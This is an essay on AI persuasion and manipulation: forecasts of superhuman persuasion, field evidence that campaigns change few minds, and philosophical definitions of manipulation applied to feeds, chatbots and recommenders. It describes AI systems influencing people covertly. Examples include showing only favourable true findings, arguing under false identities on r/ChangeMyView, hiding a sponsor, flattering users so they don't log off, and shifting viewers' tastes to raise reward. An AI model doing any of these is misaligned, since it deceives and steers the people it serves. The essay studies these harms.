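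Memory is another advantage, though an incomplete one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes systems that feed past conversations back into the model and adjust to what a person edits, ignores or follows up. Because a model can read only a limited amount at once, these systems often have to summarise a long history and lose detail. Gârbacea favours personalisation but lists psychological manipulation among its risks.

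Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the strongest version of this claim. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that far more powerful models would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people" if they were part of everyday life and had months or years to study and influence each person. He is thinking mainly of dictatorships, but he adds that AI companies could do this to their own customers. He bases the forecast on cases of "AI psychosis" and AI girlfriends. These cases show strong effects on some people, so extending the forecast to most people is a guess.

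A commenter on the blog post *slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that a system able to simulate a person accurately could test many arguments on the simulation to see which work best. The system would then send the person only the most effective message, with no sign that it had tested others.

How much this helps depends on how many messages the system tries and how accurate the simulation is. If the messages' true effects follow a bell curve, then roughly

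expected effect of the chosen message = average effect + *r* × *s* × *m*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects, *r* is the correlation between the predicted and true effects, and *m* is how many standard deviations above average the best message in a batch typically is. Suppose messages move people an average of 2 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

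| Messages tried | Effect if the simulation is perfect (*r* = 1) | Effect if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 3.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5.2 points | 3.6 points |

The first 100 messages bring most of the gain, and the next 900 add only 0.7 points even with a perfect simulation. After that, better simulations and better messages help more than extra computing time, and both plausibly improve as systems become more capable. Another participant in the discussion doubts that persuasion is mainly a matter of choosing words. Cult leaders have used drugs and social pressure, and the same sentence has a different effect coming from a large, frightening man than from a child. A simulation that leaves out such factors will have a low *r*.

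### From persuasive to unnoticed

The claim that people won't notice the influence needs separate support, because a system can be persuasive without being stealthy. Someone who changes their mind after a brilliant two-hour argument, for example, usually knows what changed it.

One argument for this view is that small changes add up. Suppose a person chats with an assistant every day for a year, and each chat moves their support for some policy by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. Their stated support probably varies by more than that from day to day, so no single chat stands out. The total change over the year depends on how much of each daily shift lasts.

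| Daily shifts of 0.1 points | Change after a year |
|---|---|
| Same direction, permanent | 36.5 points |
| Same direction, 1% of the accumulated change fades each day | 9.7 points |
| Same direction, 10% of the accumulated change fades each day | 1.0 point |
| Random direction, permanent | typically about 2 points, either way |

Shifts in individual beliefs add up to a worrying change in public opinion only if they last and mostly point the same way. Greater capability might make the shifts last longer, but their shared direction has to come from something else, such as an operator's wishes, a reward, or an accidental bias that every copy of a model shares, as in Altman's scenario. The claim that capability is dangerous whatever the objective is weakest here, because a highly capable system with no consistent slant could change many people's beliefs and still leave public opinion about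 where it was.

An assistant can also influence a reader unnoticed by choosing which true findings to show. Suppose ten true findings bear on whether a new road would cut traffic. Five favour the road and five count against it, and each multiplies the odds by 1.5 in its direction. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all ten ends at even odds. If the assistant shows only the five favourable findings and the reader takes them for a fair sample, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. The reader could check all five findings without discovering an error, because the fault lies in what the assistant left out.

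People may also stop checking an AI's answers, for good reasons. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, trusting the AI will usually be in people's interest, unlike trusting a salesman whom everyone knows to distrust, and the main question is whether people notice when something is off. If an assistant is wrong once in 100 answers and each check takes ten minutes, a person spends nearly 17 hours checking for every error found. At one error in 1,000, it takes about 167 hours. More capable systems will presumably make fewer honest mistakes, so people will check them less, and a slanted answer will be more likely to go unnoticed.

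Finally, people cannot compare their beliefs with those they would have held had they never used the system. Comparing themselves with friends is a rough substitute, but only if those friends don't use the same system. If everyone consults the same model, their beliefs shift together, and the shift looks like an ordinary change in public opinion.

A system could gradually shift people's beliefs without lying, intending to influence them, or exploiting weaknesses in how they think. Even a mediocre persuader could do this with daily access and a steady slant. Greater capability would make the influence harder to spot, mainly because people would trust the system more and it would be better at choosing what to mention.

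### How low is the ceiling?

Some skills leave little room to improve on humans. A careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no computer can do better, whereas computers now play chess far better than the world champion. If changing beliefs is more like noughts and crosses than chess, extra intelligence will achieve little. The economist Tyler Cowen, who interviewed Altman on Conversations with Tyler, responded to Altman's scenario by saying that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

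An account published by Bocconi University describes research that seemed to find a ceiling on how persuasive language models become as they grow. Once a model could write a solid, readable argument of about 200 words, making it bigger added little. When the researchers adjusted for whether the messages were legible and on topic, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. But a single short message can't answer an objection or draw on last month's conversation, so a ceiling on the persuasiveness of single messages doesn't imply one for a long relationship.

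Two evolutionary arguments also support a low ceiling on persuasion. One commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that persuading others has long affected reproduction, so human minds may already be highly optimised for it, unlike for mathematics. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that people whom strangers could easily talk into important actions would have fared badly, so we should expect people to resist short approaches from parties they don't trust. This is a good reason to doubt that one-off messages could be hypnotic, but a much weaker reason to expect people to resist an assistant they have relied on for years.

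Even a modest advantage in persuasion might be enough. *slightly super persuasion will do* points to dictators who gained enormous power with only human abilities. The post concedes that they were also lucky, but an AI could back many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress.

### Skills without a clear score

AI systems improve fastest at tasks where software can check their answers, such as mathematics and programming. Feedback on persuasion is slower and noisier, since a change of belief may not show for weeks, and then only if someone asks. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to fuzzy ones, and treats persuasion as one of the few fuzzy skills for which test results can be compared with real-world events. Tadepalli finds strong persuasive effects in studies but hardly any sign of them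 in elections or on social media.

Part of the explanation is that volunteers in a study have already agreed to listen, while a stranger's chatbot first has to get people's attention. Tadepalli sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. A feed or a popular assistant already has its users' attention, so the difficulty of getting it matters much less for the systems discussed here.

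Platforms seldom measure users' beliefs, and without such a measure to train on, a system could become superhuman at winning approval but remain ordinary at changing minds. An operator who wanted to change beliefs could survey users and train the system on their answers, but this would be slow and hard to do by accident.

Altman's predicted order of events looks doubtful for similar reasons. Linch still considers superhuman persuasion a serious near-term prospect, but now thinks it somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated.

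### Rival persuaders and protective AI

Persuaders also counteract each other. *slightly super persuasion will do* recounts a friend's objection that power works like an efficient market. Unlike software, which stays vulnerable until somebody patches it, people notice when strange things happen and push back. If every party has a persuasive AI, their efforts might largely cancel out.

Opposing influences cancel out for an individual only if that person hears both sides. Suppose two rival assistants have equal numbers of users, and one shifts its users' opinions up by 3 points while the other shifts its users' opinions down by 3. The average opinion stays the same, but everyone has moved and the two groups are 6 points further apart. If one assistant has 80% of the users, the average also moves by 1.8 points.

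A protective AI could do better by reading what the first assistant wrote and adding the five findings it omitted. Amodei accepts that there may be ways to immunise people against propaganda, but he thinks they will work only with AI of comparable power. He worries that whoever leads in AI could use each generation to build the next and so pull further ahead. A balance of AI power between countries wouldn't necessarily help their citizens, who might have no powerful AI of their own. Consumers have a more ordinary version of this problem when one company supplies both the assistant and the AI that checks it, because both may leave out the same things.

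## The view that people are hard to move and covert influence stays small

Sceptics think people are hard to influence, so even someone with an incentive to influence them and great skill at it would achieve little. They can point to decades of research on propaganda, advertising and election campaigns, much of which found that expensive attempts at persuasion changed very few minds.

### How people check what they hear

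In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that humans evolved to filter what others tell them. If listening to others had done our ancestors more harm than good, they would have stopped listening. Mercier calls this filter "open vigilance" because people guard against harmful claims but still change their minds when they get good evidence.

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that the local tap water is unsafe. They compare the claim with what they know, including that they have drunk the water for years without getting ill. They also consider the source, including whether it has been right before or sells water filters. If the claim still seems unlikely, they can ask for reasons and judge those. Anyone trying to mislead them has to get past all of these checks.

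Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, apply this argument to generative AI and elections. They cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, in which people were good at telling true news from false and erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. People usually move only slightly towards new information, and they favour their own beliefs over other people's even when they have no reason to. Changing a belief may not change anything else. For example, fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs about politics but hardly affect how people feel about a candidate or how they plan to vote.

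### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Political campaigns are a hard test of persuasion, because they spend heavily and their targets know what they want. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in US general elections. The paper also reported nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold and again found an average effect of zero.

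Their review found exceptions. According to a summary by the teaching site PoliSciData, persuasion worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. It also worked when campaigns contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect tended to fade before anyone voted.

Repetition doesn't seem to help much. Simon and Altay cite an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months. The ads had small effects on turnout, detectable only because the experiment was so large. Another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the last six weeks of the 2020 US presidential campaign and found no effect on their knowledge, polarisation, turnout or view of the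 candidates. Commercial advertising is only a little more effective. In a meta-analysis of brand advertising, spending 10% more raised sales by about 1%.

Findings like these led communication researchers to give up the "hypodermic needle" model, in which the media inject opinions into a passive audience. Most now expect smaller, indirect effects, such as changing which issues people think about.

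### Getting people to listen

In experiments, chatbots persuade people much more than campaign ads do. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a British study in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with language models and shifted their views by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, accepts such results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. The researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot, and Simon expects the difficulty of getting attention outside a study to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. David Rand, who runs such experiments, agrees that getting people to engage with a bot is a high bar, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

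Scarce attention also reduces AI's cost advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but not transformative, and the same researchers judged the traditional methods much easier to scale.

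The 2026 US midterm elections showed how high the bar is. One campaign used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied at all. Of those, 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. The average effect on everyone targeted is roughly

share who engage × average effect on those who engage

If every voter who replied had moved by 10 points, as in the British study, the average across all targeted voters would be 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points. If only those who stayed for an hour moved, the average would be between 0.017 and 0.034 points. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports similarly low willingness to engage, with 73 out of 8,000 people prepared to talk politics with an AI.

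Tadepalli also looked for effects on the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, and people can ignore an AI-made ad as easily as any other.

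Foreign propagandists haven't had much success either. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models. The report covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying. An earlier review by the Alan Turing Institute covered more than 100 national elections held since 2023. GovTech reports that the institute identified AI interference in 19 of them and found no clear sign that the interference had significantly changed a result.

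### The cost of getting caught

A company that manipulates its users also risks losing them. Simon and Altay write that for most news sources, using AI to mislead people and being exposed by competitors would be "a death sentence". Even open attempts at influence can backfire. People dislike political messages tailored too closely to them, and such messages can lower their opinion of a party they didn't already support.

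The strength of this deterrent depends on the odds of exposure. Suppose that secretly slanting a feed would raise a platform's annual revenue by 1%, and that exposure would cost it 20%. Slanting the feed pays only if the chance of exposure that year is below 5%. The deterrent is therefore much stronger against crude manipulation than against anything users can't trace. It also doesn't work on a company that hasn't noticed its feed shifting people's opinions as a side effect of engagement training. And some users who do find out will stay because their friends are on the platform.

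### Subliminal advertising and Cambridge Analytica

Earlier fears of covert influence have proved exaggerated. In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary announced that he had raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola at a cinema by flashing messages on the screen too briefly for the audience to notice. The news caused a public outcry, but Vicary later admitted that he had too little data to support the claim. Laboratory studies have since found some subliminal effects, but they are small and occur mostly in people who already have a related need, such as thirst.

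No good evidence ever appeared that Cambridge Analytica's psychological targeting was powerful, though many people credited it with helping to decide the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election. The consultancy did obtain and misuse data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Simon and Altay find that targeted political ads have small effects at best, and that the gains shrink once a campaign targets more than a few traits. In one experiment they cite, messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its generic ones. Personalisation also added little in the British study, where packing in more facts made the chatbots more persuasive.

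In both cases the most dramatic claims came from people selling the technique. AI executives who predict superhuman persuasion also benefit when people think their products are powerful, and Simon and Altay list self-serving industry claims among the reasons for exaggerated fears. The precedents are a good reason to discount such predictions, but a poorer guide to how large AI's effects will be. Vicary had almost no evidence, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues, among others, have measured chatbots changing people's minds in controlled experiments.

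Cambridge Analytica is the closer comparison, at least for a campaign that buys AI tools and still has to pay for people's attention. It fits less well for a company that runs the feed or the assistant itself, because that company can see how each person responds and adjust what it shows them next. Cambridge Analytica had a snapshot of people's data and needed someone else's platform to reach them.

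### What the missing effects can show

How reassuring it is to find no evidence of large covert effects depends on how likely that evidence was to turn up. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that such effects exist. Finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 9% if the effects would have come to light 90% of the time, but only to about 44% if they would have come to light 20% of the time.

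Elections are closer to the first case because votes and polls are public. Feeds are closer to the second, since the platforms hold the records of what people saw and outsiders can rarely run experiments. The Facebook and Instagram study shows that such experiments are possible, but it removed ads and didn't test how the rest of the feed was ranked. OpenAI's report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and successful covert operations are the most likely to be missing.

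Even a small effect can decide a close election. If 10 million people vote and one side loses by 40,000 votes, persuading just over 20,000 people to switch would reverse the result. That is about 0.2% of voters, a swing too small for Tadepalli's comparison to have revealed when the polls were off by four points. Chance events such as bad weather or a clumsy interview could also decide such a vote, but whoever controls a popular system could deliberately give it the same slant in every close race.

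An average effect of zero can also hide persuadable people. Suppose a message wins 6 votes per 100 conversations with a third of voters and loses 3 per 100 with the rest. The average is zero, but a campaign that talks only to the right third gains 6 votes per 100 conversations. Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a union-backed canvassing group in the United States, ran early experiments to find out whom it could persuade. In one state, targeting based on these experiments brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, past experience and intuition. A large platform could do the same with its A/B tests if it measured opinions as well as engagement.

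### Slow influence from a trusted source

Most of the sceptics' field evidence concerns votes in general elections, which may be among the hardest choices to change. Many people form a party loyalty early in life and judge political news by it. They are unlikely to have such lasting views on which sources to trust about nutrition, or whether to spend their evenings watching short videos. A campaign experiment that measures votes after a few weeks wouldn't detect gradual changes in these preferences.

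Psychologists find that people are more likely to believe claims they have heard before, but Simon and Altay point out that this effect disappears when people distrust the source. Repeating false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. Simon and Altay see this as a reason to doubt that repetition matters much outside the laboratory, but it is equally a reason to worry about an assistant that most of its users trust.

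Suppose someone thinks a new tram line will cost £400 million, and an assistant mentions a figure of £600 million. If they move a third of the way towards it, their estimate rises to £467 million. If the figure comes up in two later conversations and they treat it as fresh evidence each time, they end up at about £541 million. A vigilant person would realise that all three mentions came from one source, but that is harder to spot when the figure appears in answers to three different questions.

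It isn't clear that the ordinary checks work as well on software. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book, relays Mercier's explanation that people sometimes fall for bad advice because their intuitions about whom to trust evolved when they knew others face to face for years. Online, a speaker can invent a life story. Linch points to a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o argue there under false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Its accounts apparently changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's real users. The posters had asked for arguments, so the experiment doesn't answer Simon's point about attention, but it shows that fluent lies about who is speaking can fool people who are looking for flaws.

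People may also be less inclined to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people apparently see little point in trying to persuade an AI because they think it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed. One of the topics was whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people might well defend their political views more strongly.

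The attention problem is smaller still for a system that people choose to consult. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey by Ejaz and colleagues in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics and 27% trusted it for that. But Simon and Altay expect language models to gain some of the trust that people now give to experts as the models become more accurate. Campaigns are already adapting. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that helps people run for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads the team behind a tool called CampSight, which is a reason to treat this claim with some caution too.

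If half of a country used one assistant every day, and it moved them by one point on a 100-point scale, the average shift across the country would be 0.5 points. That is about three times the most generous estimate for the canvassing chatbot, even though the assistant would be only a tenth as persuasive. It is uncertain whether daily use would move people even that far, and the closest test so far supports the sceptics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found almost no change in people whose chatbot had covertly argued against their view of an economic policy.

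## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Measuring how far a system moves people's opinions doesn't show whether it persuaded or manipulated them. A chatbot could shift someone's opinion by ten points with either excellent evidence or flattery.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Plenty of ordinary influence is neither persuasion nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten examples in its 2026 revision, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making someone doubt their own judgement. Dressing up for a job interview also falls into this category, since it gives the interviewer almost no evidence about the candidate. Few people would object to it, so a definition of manipulation has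 to distinguish it from tactics such as guilt trips.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), an influential account of online manipulation, defines manipulating someone as "intentionally and covertly influencing" their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their choice. Persuasion and coercion both happen in the open. For example, a mugger's victim knows why they are handing over their wallet.

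The weaknesses can be biases that most people share, or something personal and temporary, such as a bad mood that an advertiser has detected in a teenager. On this view, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it helps people think. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, although it may still be justified.

Open guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden, but *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) gives one about a social media feed. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion, and she knows that the radical accounts she follows want to provoke her. She still comes away from Twitter more resentful of the media and the left. She seems manipulated even though nobody has hidden anything from her.

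Susser and colleagues reply that in most cases of open manipulation, the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once people know about an influence, they can allow for it when they decide. This reply fits a clumsy guilt trip well, but it fits Marianne's case poorly because she knows about the influence and still can't shake it off.

Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to vanity, no manipulation has occurred, although the salesman did what he does to everyone else. Policymakers who accepted this might decide to educate users instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, because they distinguish attempting to manipulate from succeeding, and the salesman's attempt seems enough to blame him.

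### Faulty mental states

Another approach, taken by Noggle (1996) in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone fall short of the ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Under these ideals, a belief should be true, attention should go to whatever matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation.

On this account, the radicals manipulated Marianne if her resentment is out of proportion and they knew it would be, even though she can see where it came from. The account also covers some influence that involves no falsehood, as when the assistant directed a reader's attention to half of the evidence by showing only the five findings in favour of a new road.

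It is harder to say who sets the ideals. In the 1996 version the influencer does, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) calls it influencer-centered. Under that version, someone who sincerely believes that a vaccine is poison and terrifies parents about it is not manipulating them, while a cynic who uses the same words is. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which both manipulate. But then somebody has to decide which fears are excessive, and in politics people will disagree about that as much as about anything else.

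Nagging is an awkward case for either version. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times hasn't given the parent a false belief or a misplaced emotion. The parent wants the asking to stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle now answers that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, and that doing so is also a mistake. That must be true of some parents, but others may have sensibly decided that ending the nagging is worth the price of a phone. The same doubt applies to an app that sends reminders until its user gives in and opens it.

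### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by how the influencer chose the method, not by the victim's state of mind. On this account, someone manipulates if they want a person to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person a reason to. An influencer who knows that good reasons exist still manipulates if revealing them played no part in the choice of method.

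Klenk applies this to the notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. The notifications aren't manipulative if the designers send them because they remind users why meditating is worthwhile. But if the designers would send them regardless, because they increase engagement, the notifications are manipulative even on days when a user is glad of the reminder. Guilt trips, nagging and the posts that provoke Marianne normally count as manipulation too.

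Klenk's definition also covers a great deal else. Most sellers don't choose their methods to show buyers good reasons, and parents often steer small children without explaining why. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition and is often permissible. The reply is consistent, but it makes "manipulative" a much weaker criticism. Calling a feed manipulative would be a little like calling it commercial, and a critic would still have to explain what was wrong with it.

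### Respect for deliberation

In *Defining Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) doubts that any single definition will cover everything people call manipulation, and he works through eight related ones. The one he thinks may be best for law covers intentional influence on thought or action that involves no lies or deception and "that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He treats manipulation as a matter of degree. It often works by triggering fast, automatic reactions, but it can also make things too complicated for people to think through.

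He gives the counterexamples himself. Talking to an adult as if they were a child fails to respect their capacity for choice, but it isn't necessarily manipulation, so the definition is a bit too broad. It is also too narrow, because some decisions shouldn't be deliberative. Few people fall in love by reflecting on the evidence, yet a seducer can manipulate someone into it. A girl who cries about her mother missing her school play is giving her mother relevant information if she is really upset, but manipulating her if she is faking.

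Sunstein replies that his definition covers the cases that matter most for law. For love, guilt and anger, he relies on the idea of falling short of an ideal, which he takes from Noggle and the philosopher Anne Barnhill. His definition is reasonable for credit cards and hotel fees, but it leaves a large gap for companion apps, which offer people affection.

### Four cases

Here are four invented systems. We assume for now that the managers of each company know how their system affects people and want it to have that effect.

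- A news feed shows a reader only true stories, all of which make rent control look good.
- A chatbot answers questions about pensions with dozens of accurate facts, which it selects for a sponsor that it never mentions.
- A video service pays less for old quiz shows than for new dramas. It slowly recommends more quiz shows until its viewers come to like them.
- A companion app praises its user's poems whenever the user seems about to log off.

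| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Carelessness about reasons | Disrespect for deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided feed | Yes, unless readers can easily tell that the other side is missing | Yes, if the managers think the missing stories matter | Yes, if they chose the stories only because they work | Yes, unless it amounts to deception |
| Sponsored chatbot | Yes | Yes, if it relies on users thinking it is independent | Yes, if the sponsor would have used anything that sold | Yes, if users can't digest so many facts |
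| Cheap tastes | Probably | Unclear, since liking quiz shows is no mistake | Yes | Unclear, since few tastes come from deliberation |
| Flattering companion | Only if the user doesn't see through it | Yes, if the managers think the praise is undeserved | Yes | Yes, unless the praise is a lie |

Every feed has to put something at the top, but the managers of the news feed can't use that to justify choosing an order to change how people vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good answer to arguments of this kind. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

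The sponsored chatbot comes closest to rational persuasion, because each fact gives the user something real to consider. It is also a realistic worry, since language models seem to persuade people mainly by supplying information. Disclosing the sponsor would make the influence less secret, but users would still see only one side's selection of facts and might still be unable to take it all in.

The accounts of manipulation disagree most about the quiz shows, a case that resembles Russell's fear that recommenders will change their users to suit the items. Only the carelessness account clearly counts this as manipulation, and on Klenk's own view that doesn't make the influence wrong. The claim that engagement optimisers manipulate us is therefore easier to defend for flattery than for slow changes of taste, however common either turns out to be.

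### When nobody intends the effect

Suppose the managers of the video service asked only for more viewing at lower cost, and the software found by trial and error that quiz shows achieved this. No one intended to change anybody's taste, so the service no longer meets Susser and colleagues' definition, and it is hard to find the "attempt" that Noggle's requires. Four of Sunstein's eight definitions mention intention, including the one he recommends for law. Klenk's definition still applies to the managers, because they wanted people to watch more and didn't care whether the software gave viewers a reason to.

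One response is to drop intention from the definition, since people sometimes manipulate others without a conscious plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan doesn't realise that this is her aim. Small children also manipulate their parents before they can form complicated intentions. Philosophers who insist on intention can say that the software only does something "manipulation-like", which seems accurate but gives the viewer little reassurance.

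The encyclopedia also suggests that an algorithm could count as manipulative because its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. This is probably the most useful option for assigning blame, because it gives companies a reason to look for manipulative effects. Its weakness is that designers could look hard and still miss a change in viewers' tastes, and the algorithm then wouldn't count as manipulative on this basis.

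In 2021, Klenk doubted that software itself could ever aim to show people reasons, because most AI systems couldn't even understand causes. That argument still applies to a ranking algorithm that multiplies probabilities by weights, but it is weaker for chatbots, which now routinely explain reasons.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Some philosophers conclude that manipulation has no definition, only a cluster of typical features. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is enough to pick out the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do something similar for software. They describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation can vary:

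- *Incentive*: would changing people raise the system's reward in training?
- *Intent*: does the system behave as though it is planning for that change?
- *Covertness*: how far are people unaware of the way it is trying to change them?
- *Harm*: does the change leave them worse off?

An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A language model can learn manipulative phrases from the novels in its training data and repeat them without any incentive to do so.

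Covertness is hard to define because it depends on what users are expected to know. Nearly every feed is covert if they have to know how a ranking network works, since hardly any do, but few feeds are covert if they only have to know that software chooses what they see. Carroll and colleagues still think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded, and that someone who knows about it and doesn't accept it has been coerced. Marianne's case is a problem for this argument too, because she doesn't accept the influence, but nobody is coercing her and she can close the app whenever she likes.

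Researchers need a baseline to measure harm, and Carroll and colleagues point out that several are possible. Suppose a reader's support for rent control rises from 50 to 56 on a 100-point scale during a year with one feed, but would have reached 51 with a feed in date order and 58 with a competitor's feed. The feed raised the reader's support by 5 points compared with the date-ordered feed, but lowered it by 2 compared with the competitor's. After choosing a baseline, a researcher still has to decide whether the shift was bad for the reader.

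A definition of manipulation should include harm, because intended influence can be useful. A program that chooses maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what pupils believe about fractions.

### What intent could mean for a trained system

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The system doesn't have to be conscious, and its intent doesn't excuse its designers. They include intent because almost any accident could otherwise count as manipulation. For example, a system that acts at random during training might once send a harmful, covert message that its objective happens to reward, but it seems odd to call that manipulation if the system never does it again.

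Hal Ashton, one of the paper's authors, has proposed a test based on criminal law. Applied to the video service, it would require that:

1. the recommender could have shown something other than quiz shows;
2. it can observe whether viewers develop a taste for them;
3. it foresees that showing them will produce that taste;
4. the new taste benefits it, by raising its reward.

Engineers could check three of these criteria from the catalogue, the logs and the training objective. Foresight is harder to check because they would have to find a forecast inside the network, and many systems have no separate model of the world to inspect. Tools for interpreting the inner workings of networks might eventually help.

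Another test relies only on behaviour. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Engineers could train the video recommender twice, once with simulated viewers whose tastes respond to what they watch and once with simulated viewers whose tastes never change. Suppose the first version gives quiz shows 30% of the slots for new viewers and the second gives them 10%. The first version then shows the extra 20 percentage points because changing viewers' tastes increases its reward. If both versions give quiz shows 30%, the shows were already popular, and any change in taste is a side effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans use much the same comparison to decide whether a system exploits user tampering.

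This test depends on realistic simulated viewers, which nobody has. A recommender could also pass it without foresight. An outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments could give the recommender the habit of showing quiz shows early, without the recommender predicting anything about viewers. Whether that is intent depends partly on how intent is defined. For someone trying to protect viewers, it is probably worth treating a habit as if it were intended when training selected it for its effect on them.

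### Judging a change of taste

If a system makes someone believe that a tram line will cost £600 million, other people can check that belief against the budget, but they have no similar way to check whether a taste is correct. Suppose a viewer rates an evening of each kind of programme out of ten, before and after a year with a video service.

| | Evening of drama | Evening of quiz shows |
|---|---|---|
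| Rating before | 8 | 4 |
| Rating after | 5 | 8 |

The viewer used to watch drama and now watches quiz shows. Each evening is 4 points worse by the old ratings and 3 points better by the new ones. Someone who compares the old rating of drama with the new rating of quiz shows will see that both are 8 and conclude that the evenings are no better or worse. That comparison also assumes that an 8 means the same to the viewer now as it did a year ago, which philosophers dispute.

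Judging a change in someone's preferences by their old preferences protects them from unwelcome changes, but it also counts against every taste that people are glad to have acquired. If the change is judged by their new preferences, a system can pass the test by changing them more completely, because that will make them more satisfied with the result.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes a different standard, based on people's preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recipe app that gradually changed this taste would be helpful. People also care how their preferences change. A viewer might be happy to learn to love opera from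 a friend but not from a company that had bought the rights cheaply.

A platform could find out about meta-preferences by asking. Ashton and Franklin suggest that it could show people the tastes it has inferred, so that someone who watched one 1970s musical could say it was a one-off. It could also warn people how a recommendation might change them, as film classifications warn about violence. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and take the answer into account. Many users would presumably give a lower figure than Meta would like, so Meta would have a conflict of interest. Some meta-preferences, such as a wish to hate one's neighbours more, deserve no help.

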